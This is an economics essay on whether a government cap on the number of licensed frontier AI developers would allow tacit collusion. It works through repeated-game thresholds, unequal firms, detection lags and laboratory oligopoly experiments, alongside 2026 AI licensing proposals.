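# Tacit Collusion and the Number of Licensed AI Developers Needed for Genuine Rivalry

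## Rivalry, collusion and the proposal to license a few AI developers

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's profit visibly depends on what the others do. Mobile phone networks and makers of large passenger jets are familiar examples, and developers of the most capable AI systems now form another. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of American firms doing this work at five to ten, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Some AI safety proposals would have a government decide which companies may do it. That decision would also determine how many rivals each company faces, even if the government gave no thought to competition. When a few sellers face the same rivals year after year and have no newcomers to fear, they may stop competing seriously without agreeing to do so. Working out how many licensed developers would prevent this requires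 both economic theory and an understanding of what AI developers actually compete over.

### Two petrol stations

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, each with its price on a large sign. Fuel costs each station 1.00 a litre. Both charge 1.30 and sell 100 litres an hour, so each makes a profit of 30 an hour. If one cuts its price to 1.28, it takes all the traffic and earns 56 an hour until the other responds. The other owner sees the new price and matches it an hour later, after which each station earns 28 an hour. The station that cut its price first gained 26 in that hour but now earns 2 less every hour than it did before, so the gain is gone after thirteen more hours. If both owners foresee this, neither cuts its price, and drivers keep paying 1.30 even though the owners have made no agreement.

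Economists call this tacit collusion. Rivals keep prices high, or effort low, because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder. The figures here are only illustrative, but the two-station example appears in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013), which takes it from a 1997 paper by Carlton, Gertner and Rosenfield. In that example, each station sees the other's price perfectly and can change its own immediately. Under those conditions, it would not be surprising if both stations charged the monopoly price.

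The opposite of tacit collusion is genuine rivalry, in which each firm sets its price, quality and pace according to what it could win from the others or lose to them. To tell the two apart, economists ask what would happen if the stations chose their prices once and never met again. Without the threat of retaliation, each owner would do better by slightly undercutting the other, and the price would fall to about 1.00. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm does the best it can given what the other does, and it serves as the competitive benchmark. The benchmark price need not equal cost. It would be higher if one station stood nearer the motorway, or if neither had enough fuel for all the traffic, so a comfortable profit does not by itself prove collusion.

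Explicit collusion produces the same high price through communication and agreement. Green and colleagues cite the Canadian Competition Bureau's finding that petrol retailers had telephoned one another to agree on the pump price and the timing of increases. Some retailers pleaded guilty. Reading a competitor's price sign is lawful, but agreeing on a price by telephone is illegal in nearly every country that has a competition law, and a crime in some, including Canada.

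Green and colleagues distinguish starting a collusive arrangement from keeping it going. Two station owners can maintain a high price by watching each other's signs, but they first have to settle on that price, which gives them a reason to telephone. Several prices above the benchmark would work, and the owner who moves first loses customers until the other follows. Green and colleagues think firms can only rarely get through this stage without talking. Secret discounts are a further difficulty, since an owner can't respond to a price cut that isn't on the other's sign. The formal theory of repeated dealing explains how firms sustain restraint, but very little about how they arrive at it. Using it to show that tacit collusion could last in an AI market therefore doesn't show that it would begin.

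### Price, capability and safety

Petrol is much the same everywhere, so petrol stations have little to compete on except price. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability then available, compete on at least three things. The first is the price of a subscription or of a given amount of generated text. The second is capability, meaning what the models can do and how soon the next one arrives. The third is safety, which covers how thoroughly a company tests its models, how well it guards them against misuse and how reliably they stay within their instructions.

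AI developers can compete in one area while holding back in another. Two developers might leave their subscription prices unchanged for years while spending all their spare money on better models. They might also slow their training runs together while undercutting each other on price. An observer who looked only at the pace of new releases would see fierce competition in the first case and miss the lack of competition on price. In the second case, the observer would suspect collusion and miss the price cuts.

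Shared restraint also does different kinds of harm. If developers avoid competing on price, customers pay more. If they avoid competing on safety, every developer would do the minimum, because each expects rivals to match any costly improvement at once, leaving it no lasting advantage. The people harmed may never have bought the product. Restraint on capability is harder to judge, since some people in the industry want it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it pacing, by which he means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for such a slowdown and also asks that companies compete on safety.

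It is uncertain whether firms compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how hiring could make them do so. He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such conversations those companies become interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in the matter, but the mechanism is plausible where a few hundred researchers are very valuable to every employer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives a more detached account. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.) It argues that competition gives developers reasons to scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research and build safer products. Competition encourages safer products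 only if customers want safety and can recognise it, and most customers cannot tell whether a model would resist a determined attacker, though they can easily compare prices and capabilities.

The rivalry over capability in 2026 looks genuine. Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, describes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* a handful of companies in an outright race for market share and investors' cash, and adds that Anthropic is winning. The race is not evidence either way on whether prices are competitive. Slowing down is also not collusion in itself. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that at the end of November Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve the next. The delay would be part of a collusive pattern only if it depended on rivals holding back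 too, rather than being something Anthropic would do regardless.

### Between a single project and an open race

Proposals to license several developers try to avoid both a single project, run or closely supervised by a government, and an unregulated race, in which developers neglect safety for fear of falling behind. Forethought expects a single project to sell less access to its systems, since it would have no competitor to keep up with, and to face fewer outsiders with the expertise to expose malpractice. The government could write checks and balances into the project's charter, but it could later reverse them, whereas a company with rivals must satisfy its customers to survive. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that merging the Western projects into one would do more harm than good. It also mentions a middle course, in which several private developers continue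 but need a central body's approval before they train significantly more capable AI.

The middle course of licensing a few developers would preserve customers' choice, give each developer competitors with the skill and motive to expose its faults, and let the regulator slow development. The first two benefits assume that the few remaining developers behave as rivals.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), describes a model in which ordinary companies develop AGI, investors worldwide may buy their shares, and a host government sets the safety rules. The one-company form, OGI-1, has a single listed firm. The government helps it gain a big lead through subsidies and rules that impede competitors, such as limits on their access to advanced chips. The firm may buy its rivals, and the government may agree to waive antitrust law. In an appendix,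 Bostrom notes that the United States could also make it illegal to run such a project without a licence and then issue only one. The several-company form, OGI-N, has neither the mergers nor the special help, so it is close to the present market.

Bostrom does not favor either form. He reasons that if AGI is just another general-purpose technology, competition should bring faster progress and better value for consumers. If it carries extraordinary risks, the leading developer may need to pause at a critical point, which would be very hard with competitors close behind. He also expects OGI-N to spread the gains more widely, because competing firms would pass on to customers a substantial part of the profit that a monopolist would keep.

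That last expectation depends on genuine rivalry. Companies that colluded tacitly could keep most of the monopoly profit and divide it among several groups of shareholders instead of one. Bostrom notes in passing that investors who cannot tell which company will win could buy shares in all the plausible contenders. This adds to the worry, because a shareholder with a stake in every contender gains little when one takes customers from another. Investors with such broad holdings already exist. According to a figure Bostrom cites, three asset managers together control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies. That figure does not show how much such owners soften competition in practice, but anyone proposing a model that encourages wide shareholding should not assume they have no effect.

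Amodei's proposals for legislation would regulate AI models without restricting who owns them or how many companies may develop them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called for rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model's release if the results showed unacceptable risk. The November essay adds evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve AI, and pacing.

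### Open licences and capped ones

People debating AI licensing seldom say whether they mean an open licence or a licence cap. Under an open licence, every developer that meets the standard may operate, so a newcomer can still enter and disrupt tacit collusion among existing developers. A licence cap is a legal limit on how many companies may develop frontier models, and it shuts newcomers out however good their work is. New York, for example, gives a driving licence to anyone who passes the test but issues only a fixed number of medallions for yellow taxis. Aircraft certification and Amodei's scheme are both open licences, while Bostrom's single licence is a cap of one.

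An open licence can act as a cap if only large companies can afford to qualify. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports that Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that only it can easily meet. (The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences.) Sacks predicts long waits for approval and says AI is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei replies that the rules he favours burden the frontier companies and often exempt firms with small revenues or small training budgets. Kahn favours regulation and notes that San Francisco has food safety rules and still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

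Kahn's restaurant example is limited evidence, because opening a restaurant does not cost a billion dollars. Where training alone costs that much, compliance may add little to the expense. The queue Sacks describes is the more serious obstacle, since a delay of some months could deprive a challenger of its chance to compete. The exemptions do not fully solve the problem, because they protect firms only while they are small and lapse at about the time a growing firm becomes a rival to the leaders.

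A cap matters only if more companies would enter without it. Forethought suggests, as a rough test, that the market has room for a second project where the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, because half the revenue still covers the cost. The same reasoning gives room for a third at three times the cost. But this test treats total revenue as fixed, and rivalry lowers prices. A market could therefore hold more developers if they colluded than if they competed, so the number of surviving firms is a poor guide to how hard they compete.

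*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* raised an older objection to licences of either kind. It argued that a regulator could not enforce them, since requiring a licence does not stop malicious actors. This objection is strongest for small models. A frontier training run needs so much money and hardware that few developers could hide one from their own government, though a government has less power over developers abroad. Enforcement is not the only missing part. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's June 2026 plan for governing frontier AI gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on thresholds, measurement methods or the bodies that would carry out assessments.

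### The law in December 2026

Congress has passed no law that requires frontier developers to obtain a licence or caps their number. California, New York and Illinois have laws requiring developers to disclose safety information. The main federal instrument is an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

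Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger bills that had been proposed by December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act is the closest to licensing because a developer would need approval before each release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.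 The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A fourth bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would require a federal permit for work on "advanced" AI, and a new department would decide what counts as advanced (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). These accounts of the four bills mention no limit on the number of developers.

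The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the makers of the largest models, and China's 2023 rules require companies to register many public chatbots, but neither limits the number of developers. No country is known to cap the number of licences for frontier AI, though only a full survey of national laws could confirm that none does.

No author appears to have proposed a number of licensees. Bostrom leaves the N in OGI-N open, though he says that anyone who wants the government and the leading developer to have substantial influence has a reason to keep the number of top companies "very small", which could mean two or five. Forethought compares one project with several. The debate has been about one developer or many, and the difference between three and six, which an economist would ask about first, has received little attention.

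As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models. SpaceX and Meta also compete, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists executives from all five companies at the White House meeting in September. Chinese developers compete too, but American licences would not reach them. A cap of three imposed today would probably lock in the current leaders, while a cap of five would leave room for SpaceX and Meta, which have to catch up.

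## How firms can hold back without an agreement

Whether three licensed developers would compete less fiercely than five depends on what one of them could gain by competing harder while the others held back, and on what it would lose afterwards. Economists first made this comparison for cartels. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that sellers would like to share a monopolist's profit and asked why they so often fail. He argued that the difficulty lies in enforcing their agreement. A seller that secretly breaks it earns more than one that keeps it, so the others must be able to detect the breach and respond, which is easier in some markets than in others.

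Friedman (1971) showed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* that firms can hold back from competing without an agreement like the one Stigler's sellers had to enforce. A supergame is a game that the same players repeat indefinitely. In Friedman's version, each firm independently holds back as long as all the others do, and returns to ordinary competition for good once anyone undercuts. If the firms care enough about later profits, none of them gains by undercutting first.

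### The comparison each firm makes

In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, written for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) analyse the simplest case. Several firms sell an identical product at the same cost per unit. Customers buy from the cheapest firm, every firm learns all the prices after each round, and no firm knows of a last round.

Suppose a monopolist in this market would earn 60 million a year. If three firms all charge the monopoly price and divide the customers equally, each earns 20 million a year. One of them can cut its price slightly and take nearly all of the 60 million, but only until the year ends. The others then lower their prices to cost, which is the competitive benchmark here, and no firm makes a profit again. The firm must therefore choose between earning nearly 60 million once and earning 20 million every year.

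Money later is worth less than money now. The discount factor, written d, is the value today of one unit of profit received a period later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, d is 1/1.10, or about 0.91. Twenty million a year for ever is worth 20 × (1 + d + d² + ...), which adds up to 20/(1 − d). Holding back pays if 20/(1 − d) is at least 60, which means that d must be at least two-thirds. For any monopoly profit M and any number of firms n, the condition is

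(M/n) × 1/(1 − d) ≥ M, which simplifies to d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest one at which holding back is at least as profitable for each firm as undercutting. It is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.80 for five. This means two firms can collude at interest rates up to 100% per round, three at up to 50%, four at up to 33% and five at up to 25%. The condition doesn't depend on M, so in this model the size of the market doesn't affect how hard it is to collude. An extra firm makes collusion harder because each firm has a smaller share of the profit to protect and can take more customers from the others by cutting its price.

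The threat of retaliation deters firms only if they would want to carry it out. A permanent return to the benchmark meets this condition, because once every rival prices at cost, a firm can do no better than to do the same. In the simplest market no harsher punishment is possible, since a firm can always avoid losses by selling nothing. Harsher punishments do exist in other markets. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a targeted rival.

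Not knowing when the market will end also helps firms hold back. If they knew it would close in ten years, each would undercut in the tenth year, when rivals could no longer retaliate. Holding back in the ninth year could not then preserve higher prices in the tenth, so they would undercut in the ninth year too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

In this example, the firms can sustain any price up to the monopoly price if their discount factor is above the critical level, but no price above cost if it is below. In most other models, the highest price they can sustain rises gradually as they become more patient. A market that fails the test for full collusion may therefore still have prices well above the benchmark.

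### When firms choose quantities

Some firms, such as oil producers, decide how much to produce and then take whatever price clears the market. Frontier developers are similar in that they order chips and data centres long before they know what customers will pay. Colluding firms in such a market produce less than they would at the benchmark, and a firm cheats by producing more.

The arithmetic has one more term, because firms that compete in quantities still make some profit at the benchmark. A firm that cheats earns a high profit for one round and the benchmark profit from then on. Holding back pays if

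d ≥ (cheating profit − colluding profit) / (cheating profit − benchmark profit).

In this example market, production costs nothing and the price is 120 minus the firms' total output. Their combined profit is highest, at 3,600, when they produce 60 units in total. The table gives each firm's profit per round, then the critical discount factor for this market and for the price-setting one.

| Firms | Colluding | Benchmark | Cheating | Critical d, quantities | Critical d, prices |
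|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 2,025 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,600 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 900 | 576 | 1,406 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 720 | 400 | 1,296 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The same steps work for any straight-line demand curve. If the price is A minus total output, each firm earns A²/4n by colluding, A²/(n+1)² at the benchmark and A²(n+1)²/16n² in the round when it cheats. Putting these profits into the condition gives a critical discount factor of (n+1)²/(n²+6n+1).

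This threshold rises more slowly for two reasons. First, a firm gains less by breaking ranks. With five firms, a price-cutter takes the whole market and multiplies its profit by five, but a firm that expands its output pushes down the price of everything it sells, so its profit rises only from 720 to 1,296. Second, retaliation does not lose its force as quickly. Among price-setting firms, it costs each firm its share of the monopoly profit, which shrinks with every added firm. Among quantity-setting firms, it leaves each firm with the benchmark profit, which at first shrinks faster than that share, so the loss grows from 200 a round with two firms to 324 with four. As a result, ten firms choosing quantities need about as much patience as four firms choosing prices.

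With two firms, collusion is slightly harder to sustain when they choose quantities than when they choose prices. Ivaldi and colleagues do not rank the two kinds of market in general, because cheating is less tempting where firms choose quantities, but retaliation also hurts less.

Collusion on capacity is harder when the capacity lasts for decades, because a firm that builds a paper mill before its rivals do may leave them no choice but to adapt. In work on a European paper merger that Ivaldi and colleagues report, Kai-Uwe Kühn showed that firms cannot collude on capacity at all if demand is constant and plants never wear out. This result is weaker when demand grows quickly or plants wear out quickly, because firms must keep building and can retaliate with their next plant. AI data centres are closer to that case, because demand for computing is growing and chips go out of date within a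 few years.

The thresholds don't account for the fact that permanent retaliation hurts the punishers as much as the culprit. All of them would gain by forgiving and going back to the high price, and a firm that expected forgiveness would have less reason to keep its own price high in the first place. *Renegotiation in the repeated Cournot model* (2005) allows only punishments that firms would still carry out despite a version of this temptation. With linear demand, nine firms choosing quantities then cannot sustain an equal division of the monopoly profit, however patient they are. This is one of the few theoretical results in which the number of firms alone rules out full collusion, but it does not rule out milder restraint and is of little help in choosing between three licences and six.

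### Slow responses and markets that may not last

So far the rivals have answered a price cut after one round. The detection lag, the time between a firm's departure from shared restraint and its rivals' response, may be much longer. Ivaldi and colleagues extend the two-firm case to prices that stay fixed for T periods, and the calculation is the same if the rivals simply take T periods to notice. The cheating firm now collects the whole monopoly profit T times, which is worth M × (1 − d^T)/(1 − d). Comparing this with its share of the profit for ever gives

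d^T ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Suppose d is 0.9 a year, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 11%. With a lag of one year, the left-hand side is 0.9 and up to ten firms can collude, with ten exactly at the limit. With a lag of two years, it is 0.81 and up to five firms can collude. With three years, it is 0.73 and the maximum is three firms. At seven years it falls below one half, and even two firms would undercut each other.

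Shorter lags have the opposite effect. If rivals respond within a month, 114 firms could share the monopoly profit under the same formula. The figure is useful mainly as a warning about the model, since no one expects that to happen. At ordinary interest rates, almost any small group of firms is patient enough to collude if rivals respond quickly, so their ability to collude depends far more on the speed of that response than on how much their managers care about the future.

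A firm also has less reason to protect future profits if the market may not last. Ivaldi and colleagues consider a drastic innovation, one that drives the existing firms out. If an outsider makes such an innovation with probability h each year, the firms survive to collect next year's profit with probability 1 − h, so each behaves as if its discount factor were d(1 − h). *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) shows that n firms can collude only if d is at least (1 − 1/n)/(1 − h). With h at one half, two firms can collude only if they value next year's profit as highly as this year's.

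Ivaldi and colleagues find the same threshold for two firms if one of them innovates and drives out the other. They assume that cheating does not change a firm's chance of becoming the monopolist, so that chance does not affect the choice between cheating and colluding. The assumption may fail in AI. If a firm cuts its price and the customers it wins bring in revenue for research, cheating raises its chance of making the next breakthrough. Collusion is then harder to sustain than the formula implies.

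The two extensions can be combined by replacing d with d(1 − h) throughout. If d = 0.9 and the chance of upheaval is one in five each year, the effective discount factor is 0.72. At most three firms can then collude if the lag is one year, and at most two if it is two years. With a three-year lag, even two firms cannot collude.

Growth, by contrast, makes collusion easier to sustain. If the market's profits grow at a rate g each year, the discount factor is multiplied by 1 + g, because next year's profit is larger and more worth protecting. Growth of 25% a year would exactly offset a one-in-five chance of upheaval. Courts and the European Commission have often treated growth as an obstacle to collusion, and Ivaldi and colleagues reconcile the two views by pointing out that growing markets usually attract new firms. They add that the direct effect of growth may prevail where something, such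 as patents, keeps new firms out. A licence cap would also keep them out.

### Why the number of firms does not decide

In these examples the number of price-setting firms that could collude ranged from none to 114, although their interest rate never changed. A statement such as "four firms are enough for genuine rivalry" therefore has no basis in the model unless it specifies a detection lag and a chance of upheaval. Adding a price-setting firm of the same kind makes collusion harder if everything else stays equal, though the size of this effect is less clear than its direction. A licence cap also affects who can enter and which firms remain, so everything else does not stay equal.

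Stigler came to a similar view without using a repeated game. He assumed that sellers give secret discounts and that rivals infer cheating from lost customers. In his model, the total business a seller could win without arousing suspicion rose roughly in proportion to the number of rivals. It fell as the number of customers per seller rose, because a steady loss is easier to distinguish from chance among many customers. He concluded that the number of buyers, the share of them who are new and the relative sizes of the firms matter as much as the number of rivals.

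Firms that meet in several markets can also collude where the simple threshold would rule it out. Ivaldi and colleagues imagine two firms that have one market to themselves and share a second, equally profitable market with a third firm. Collusion in the second market alone requires a discount factor of 0.67, but 0.60 is enough if the two firms treat both markets together. They leave the third firm 40% of the second market so that it has no reason to undercut them, and neither of them cheats there for fear of a price war in the first. Large technology companies are in a somewhat similar position. Google and Meta, for instance, also compete for advertising. Counting the licensed developers in one market would not capture this contact in other markets.

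### Many outcomes are possible

Competing hard in every round remains an equilibrium, however patient the firms are. In 1986 Fudenberg and Maskin proved a general form of the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce almost any set of payoffs in which each player gets more than the worst the others could force on it.

The two petrol stations, for example, could settle on 1.30, 1.22 or 1.05 a litre. They need not divide the customers equally. With two firms, the one with the smaller share s holds back if d is at least 1 − s. At d = 0.9 per round, a station would therefore hold back with as little as 10% of the customers. Farrell remarks in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects* that in repeated-game models it seems that "almost anything can happen".

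Firms that never talk must all settle on the same one of these outcomes, which is harder on some subjects than others. Stigler thought collusion less feasible the less clear it was which policy would maximise joint profit. His examples ranged from favourable legislation, where an industry's interest is usually clear, to directions of research, where it is least clear. Ivaldi and colleagues raise a related problem for firms with different products. Even if each firm can see everything the others do, it may not know whether holding back means avoiding only price cuts or quality improvements too. By this reasoning, AI developers would find it easier to settle tacitly on a subscription price, which is a single public number, than on how fast to advance, which each company may measure differently.

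Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, models firms that lack full mutual understanding. The firms all know that they will at least match any price increase, but they do not know who should lead or how high the leader should go. Prices rise, then settle below the highest level the firms could have sustained with full mutual understanding. If he is right, the thresholds indicate whether the monopoly price could last, but they overstate how high tacit collusion would raise prices.

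*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies firms that choose quantities and learn from a limited number of past rounds. If the firms remember enough rounds, value the future enough and observe the market with little error, some settings of the learning process lead them to collude in every outcome that is stable in the long run. The result shows that restraint can arise without communication, but only for suitably chosen settings, and it does not establish whether real companies or their pricing software learn in this way.

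Asker and Nocke (2021), in *Collusion, Mergers, and Related Antitrust Issues*, a survey of the field, judge the theory's predictive power to be poor. Economists still cannot say with confidence why firms form cartels in some industries and not in others. They also do not understand well why cartel members talk so much, since members in the basic model have no need to. If members talk because they could not otherwise settle on an outcome, tacit collusion is rarer than the thresholds suggest. Experimenters can test this in laboratory markets, where they can forbid conversation.

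### Unequal firms

The basic formula also assumes that the firms are identical. In a group of n price-setting firms, each needs a market share of at least 1 − d to make holding back worthwhile, so at least one will undercut the others if n such shares add up to more than the whole market. With equal shares, this is the same threshold as in the basic formula. With unequal shares, the smallest firm is the first to undercut, because it has the most sales to gain and the least future profit to lose. At d = 0.9 and a lag of three years, a firm with less than 27% of the market would undercut.

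Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into market shares alone, because they usually reflect underlying differences between firms, such as their costs. Suppose one petrol station pays 1.10 a litre for its fuel and the other still pays 1.00, while drivers buy the same total amount at any price up to 1.30. In a price war, the lower-cost station can charge just under 1.10 and serve everyone, earning about 0.10 on every litre sold in the market. If both stations hold back and charge 1.30, it earns 0.30 a litre on half the sales, or an average of 0.15 across all litres sold. Retaliation would therefore take away only a third of its profit, and the critical discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.75, the same as for four equal firms. If the cost gap were wider than 0.15, the lower-cost station would prefer the price war.

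The stations can partly repair this by letting the cheaper one serve more drivers. The best division gives it 60% of the customers and lowers the threshold to 0.60. But the more expensive station would have to accept 40% without anyone proposing it, and firms rarely arrive at an uneven division as naturally as an equal one.

A better product has the same effect as a lower cost in this economic model. If customers value one developer's AI much more than its rivals', that developer can cut its price, take most of the market and easily withstand retaliation. Collusion on price should therefore be harder while one company is well ahead and easier once several offer similar products.

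Differences in patience matter too. Companies that need quick revenue, or expect to be sold, may care little about profits some years away. Economists call a firm a maverick if its different position makes it unwilling to go along with the others. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two patient firms and one maverick. If the patient firms have a discount factor of 0.9, each will accept 10% of the market. That leaves 80% for the maverick, which is enough to keep it from undercutting them unless its own discount factor is below 0.2. If the patient firms have a discount factor of 0.7, they can offer the maverick only 40%, and it will undercut them if its discount factor is below 0.6. A single maverick can therefore break up a group that would otherwise collude, but the others may be able to prevent this by ceding it a larger share of the market.

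When capacity is limited, adding firms can even make collusion easier. Compte and colleagues (2002), as reported by Ivaldi and colleagues, studied markets that no firm can serve alone. If the smaller firms together cannot serve the whole market either, the critical discount factor equals the largest firm's share of total capacity. Two equal firms then need 0.50, as before, but six equal firms need only 0.17, because a small firm that cheats has little spare output to win customers with. If the largest of the six has 60% of the capacity, they need 0.60. Once the smaller firms can serve everyone, the threshold depends on total capacity and rises with it. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent of capacity is computing power, so a shortage of chips could make collusion easier even among many licensees.

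A merger changes both the number of firms and how alike they are, and these changes can have opposite effects on collusion. Igami and Sugaya fitted a repeated game to the vitamin cartels of the 1990s and simulated mergers among vitamin C producers. Some mergers could have prolonged that cartel, while others could have weakened it further, depending on the remaining firms' costs. A government that reduced the number of AI developers from six to four would face the same uncertainty. Removing the two weakest might leave four similar companies that could easily hold back, while merging those two into the leader might leave the leader with no reason to do so.

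### Doubt about who cheated

In the basic model, every firm knows at once when a rival cuts its price. When discounts are private, a firm sees only that it has lost some customers, which may have happened by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this with a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds may just be unlucky if he loses 20 out of 50, but he has good reason to suspect the die if he loses 400 out of 1,000. Green and Porter showed in 1984 that firms that retaliate on weak evidence will sometimes start price wars when nobody has cheated. Waiting for strong evidence, however, gives a cheat longer to profit.

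Uncertainty about what rivals are doing hinders collusion more when firms differ in size. *Collusion under Private Monitoring with Asymmetric Capacity Constraints* (Garrod and Olczak, 2014) studies firms of different sizes that see only their own prices and sales. A very small firm that cheats takes so few customers that its larger rivals cannot easily tell the loss from a fall in demand. The rivals end up retaliating by mistake more often, which lowers the average price that collusion can achieve. Giving the smallest firm more capacity raises that average price and makes collusion easier to sustain, while giving the largest firm more makes collusion harder to sustain, because that firm has more to gain from cheating and less to fear from retaliation.

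Customers are not necessarily better off when firms are unequal, because a firm with most of the capacity can charge high prices without its rivals' cooperation. Garrod and Olczak find that when demand fluctuates enough, equal firms that collude imperfectly charge less on average than unequal firms that do not collude. A regulator that licensed one very large developer and several small ones to prevent tacit collusion could therefore leave customers paying more than if it had licensed developers of equal size.

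## What laboratory markets show about the number of firms

In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets the number of firms and the demand curve and decides whether the firms may talk. The competitive benchmark can therefore be calculated exactly, while economists who study a real industry have to estimate it. The participants are usually students, each of whom plays one firm for an hour or two and keeps part of the firm's profit in cash.

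The best-known result comes from *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), by Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler. They reviewed earlier experiments in which firms chose quantities, and ran their own with two to five firms. Pairs sometimes colluded, while groups of three produced roughly the non-collusive benchmark quantity. Groups of four and five never colluded, and some produced so much that the price fell almost to cost.

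The title echoes a 1973 theoretical paper in which Reinhard Selten argued that four are few and six are many. In his model, firms first decide whether to join a cartel. The members then sign binding production quotas, and any outsiders choose their output after seeing those quotas. The earlier example market, where the price is 120 minus total output and production costs nothing, shows why the number of firms matters. If all four firms join, each earns 900. If one stays out, the other three maximize their profit by producing 60 in total, and the outsider produces 30 and also earns 900, so it gains nothing by leaving. With five firms, each member earns only 720, while a lone outsider still earns 900. Every firm would then prefer the others to form the cartel without it, and with six firms a cartel rarely forms.

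The firms in Selten's model can enforce their agreement, but the students could not sign contracts or talk to each other, so it is not surprising that their collusion broke down in smaller groups than in his model. His threshold would be relevant if a government enforced an agreement among licensed developers.

### Three firms, four firms and longer games

Earlier experiments did not clearly show whether a fourth firm made any difference. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined those results in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* and added two experiments with 368 participants. Tacit collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four. The drop from three to four occurred whether the firms chose prices or quantities, and whether they were equal or unequal.

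In *24*, Klaus Abbink and Jordi Brandts studied firms whose costs rise as they produce more, a setting in which many different prices can be an equilibrium even in a single round. They report less collusion and lower average prices as the number of firms grew from two to four. In markets with more than two firms, the most common price was 24, which participants reached without talking. A simple model in which firms imitate one another reproduces this result. Firms can therefore settle on a common price without communicating, but it is not necessarily the most profitable one.

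Most such experiments last a few dozen rounds, which may be too short for people to learn to restrict output. Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2015) ran markets of two and three firms for 1,200 rounds. Output was very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds and then fell slowly towards the monopoly level. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with markets of two and four firms. Their 36 participants in Heidelberg chose a quantity every four seconds without knowing the demand curve, but after each round they saw what every firm in their market had produced and earned.

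Three of the six two-firm markets reached the monopoly output and kept to it, while the other three settled near the benchmark. None of the six four-firm markets became permanently collusive, though one came close around round 800 before returning to the benchmark. Over the last 400 rounds, the four-firm groups produced so much that they earned little more than half the benchmark profit. Imitation is a likely reason. All firms in such a market sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, the firm that produces most earns most. If the others copy it, total output rises and everyone's profit falls.

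A licence cap would last for years, so the long games are a better guide than the short ones. Their results suggest that four firms would keep competing, though this evidence comes from only six groups. They also suggest that three firms are more likely to collude than Huck and colleagues' results indicated.

### Changing opponents

Some of the difference between two firms and four is unrelated to retaliation. In *Price competition and market concentration*, Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) drew twelve students into new groups of two, three or four for each of ten rounds. Every student wrote down a number from 2 to 100. The student with the lowest number in each group won that many points and the others won nothing, so the benchmark was a bid of 2.

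In the first round, students bid about the same regardless of group size. By the tenth, the average winning bids in the two sessions for each group size were 38 and 36 in pairs, 5 and 3 in groups of three, and 2.4 and 2 in groups of four. Yet students in pairs were unlikely to face the same rival in the next round, so they had little chance to punish anyone. When Dufwenberg and Gneezy drew the pairs from 24 students instead of twelve, making a second meeting even less likely, the winning bids ended at about 21 and 24, still far above 2.

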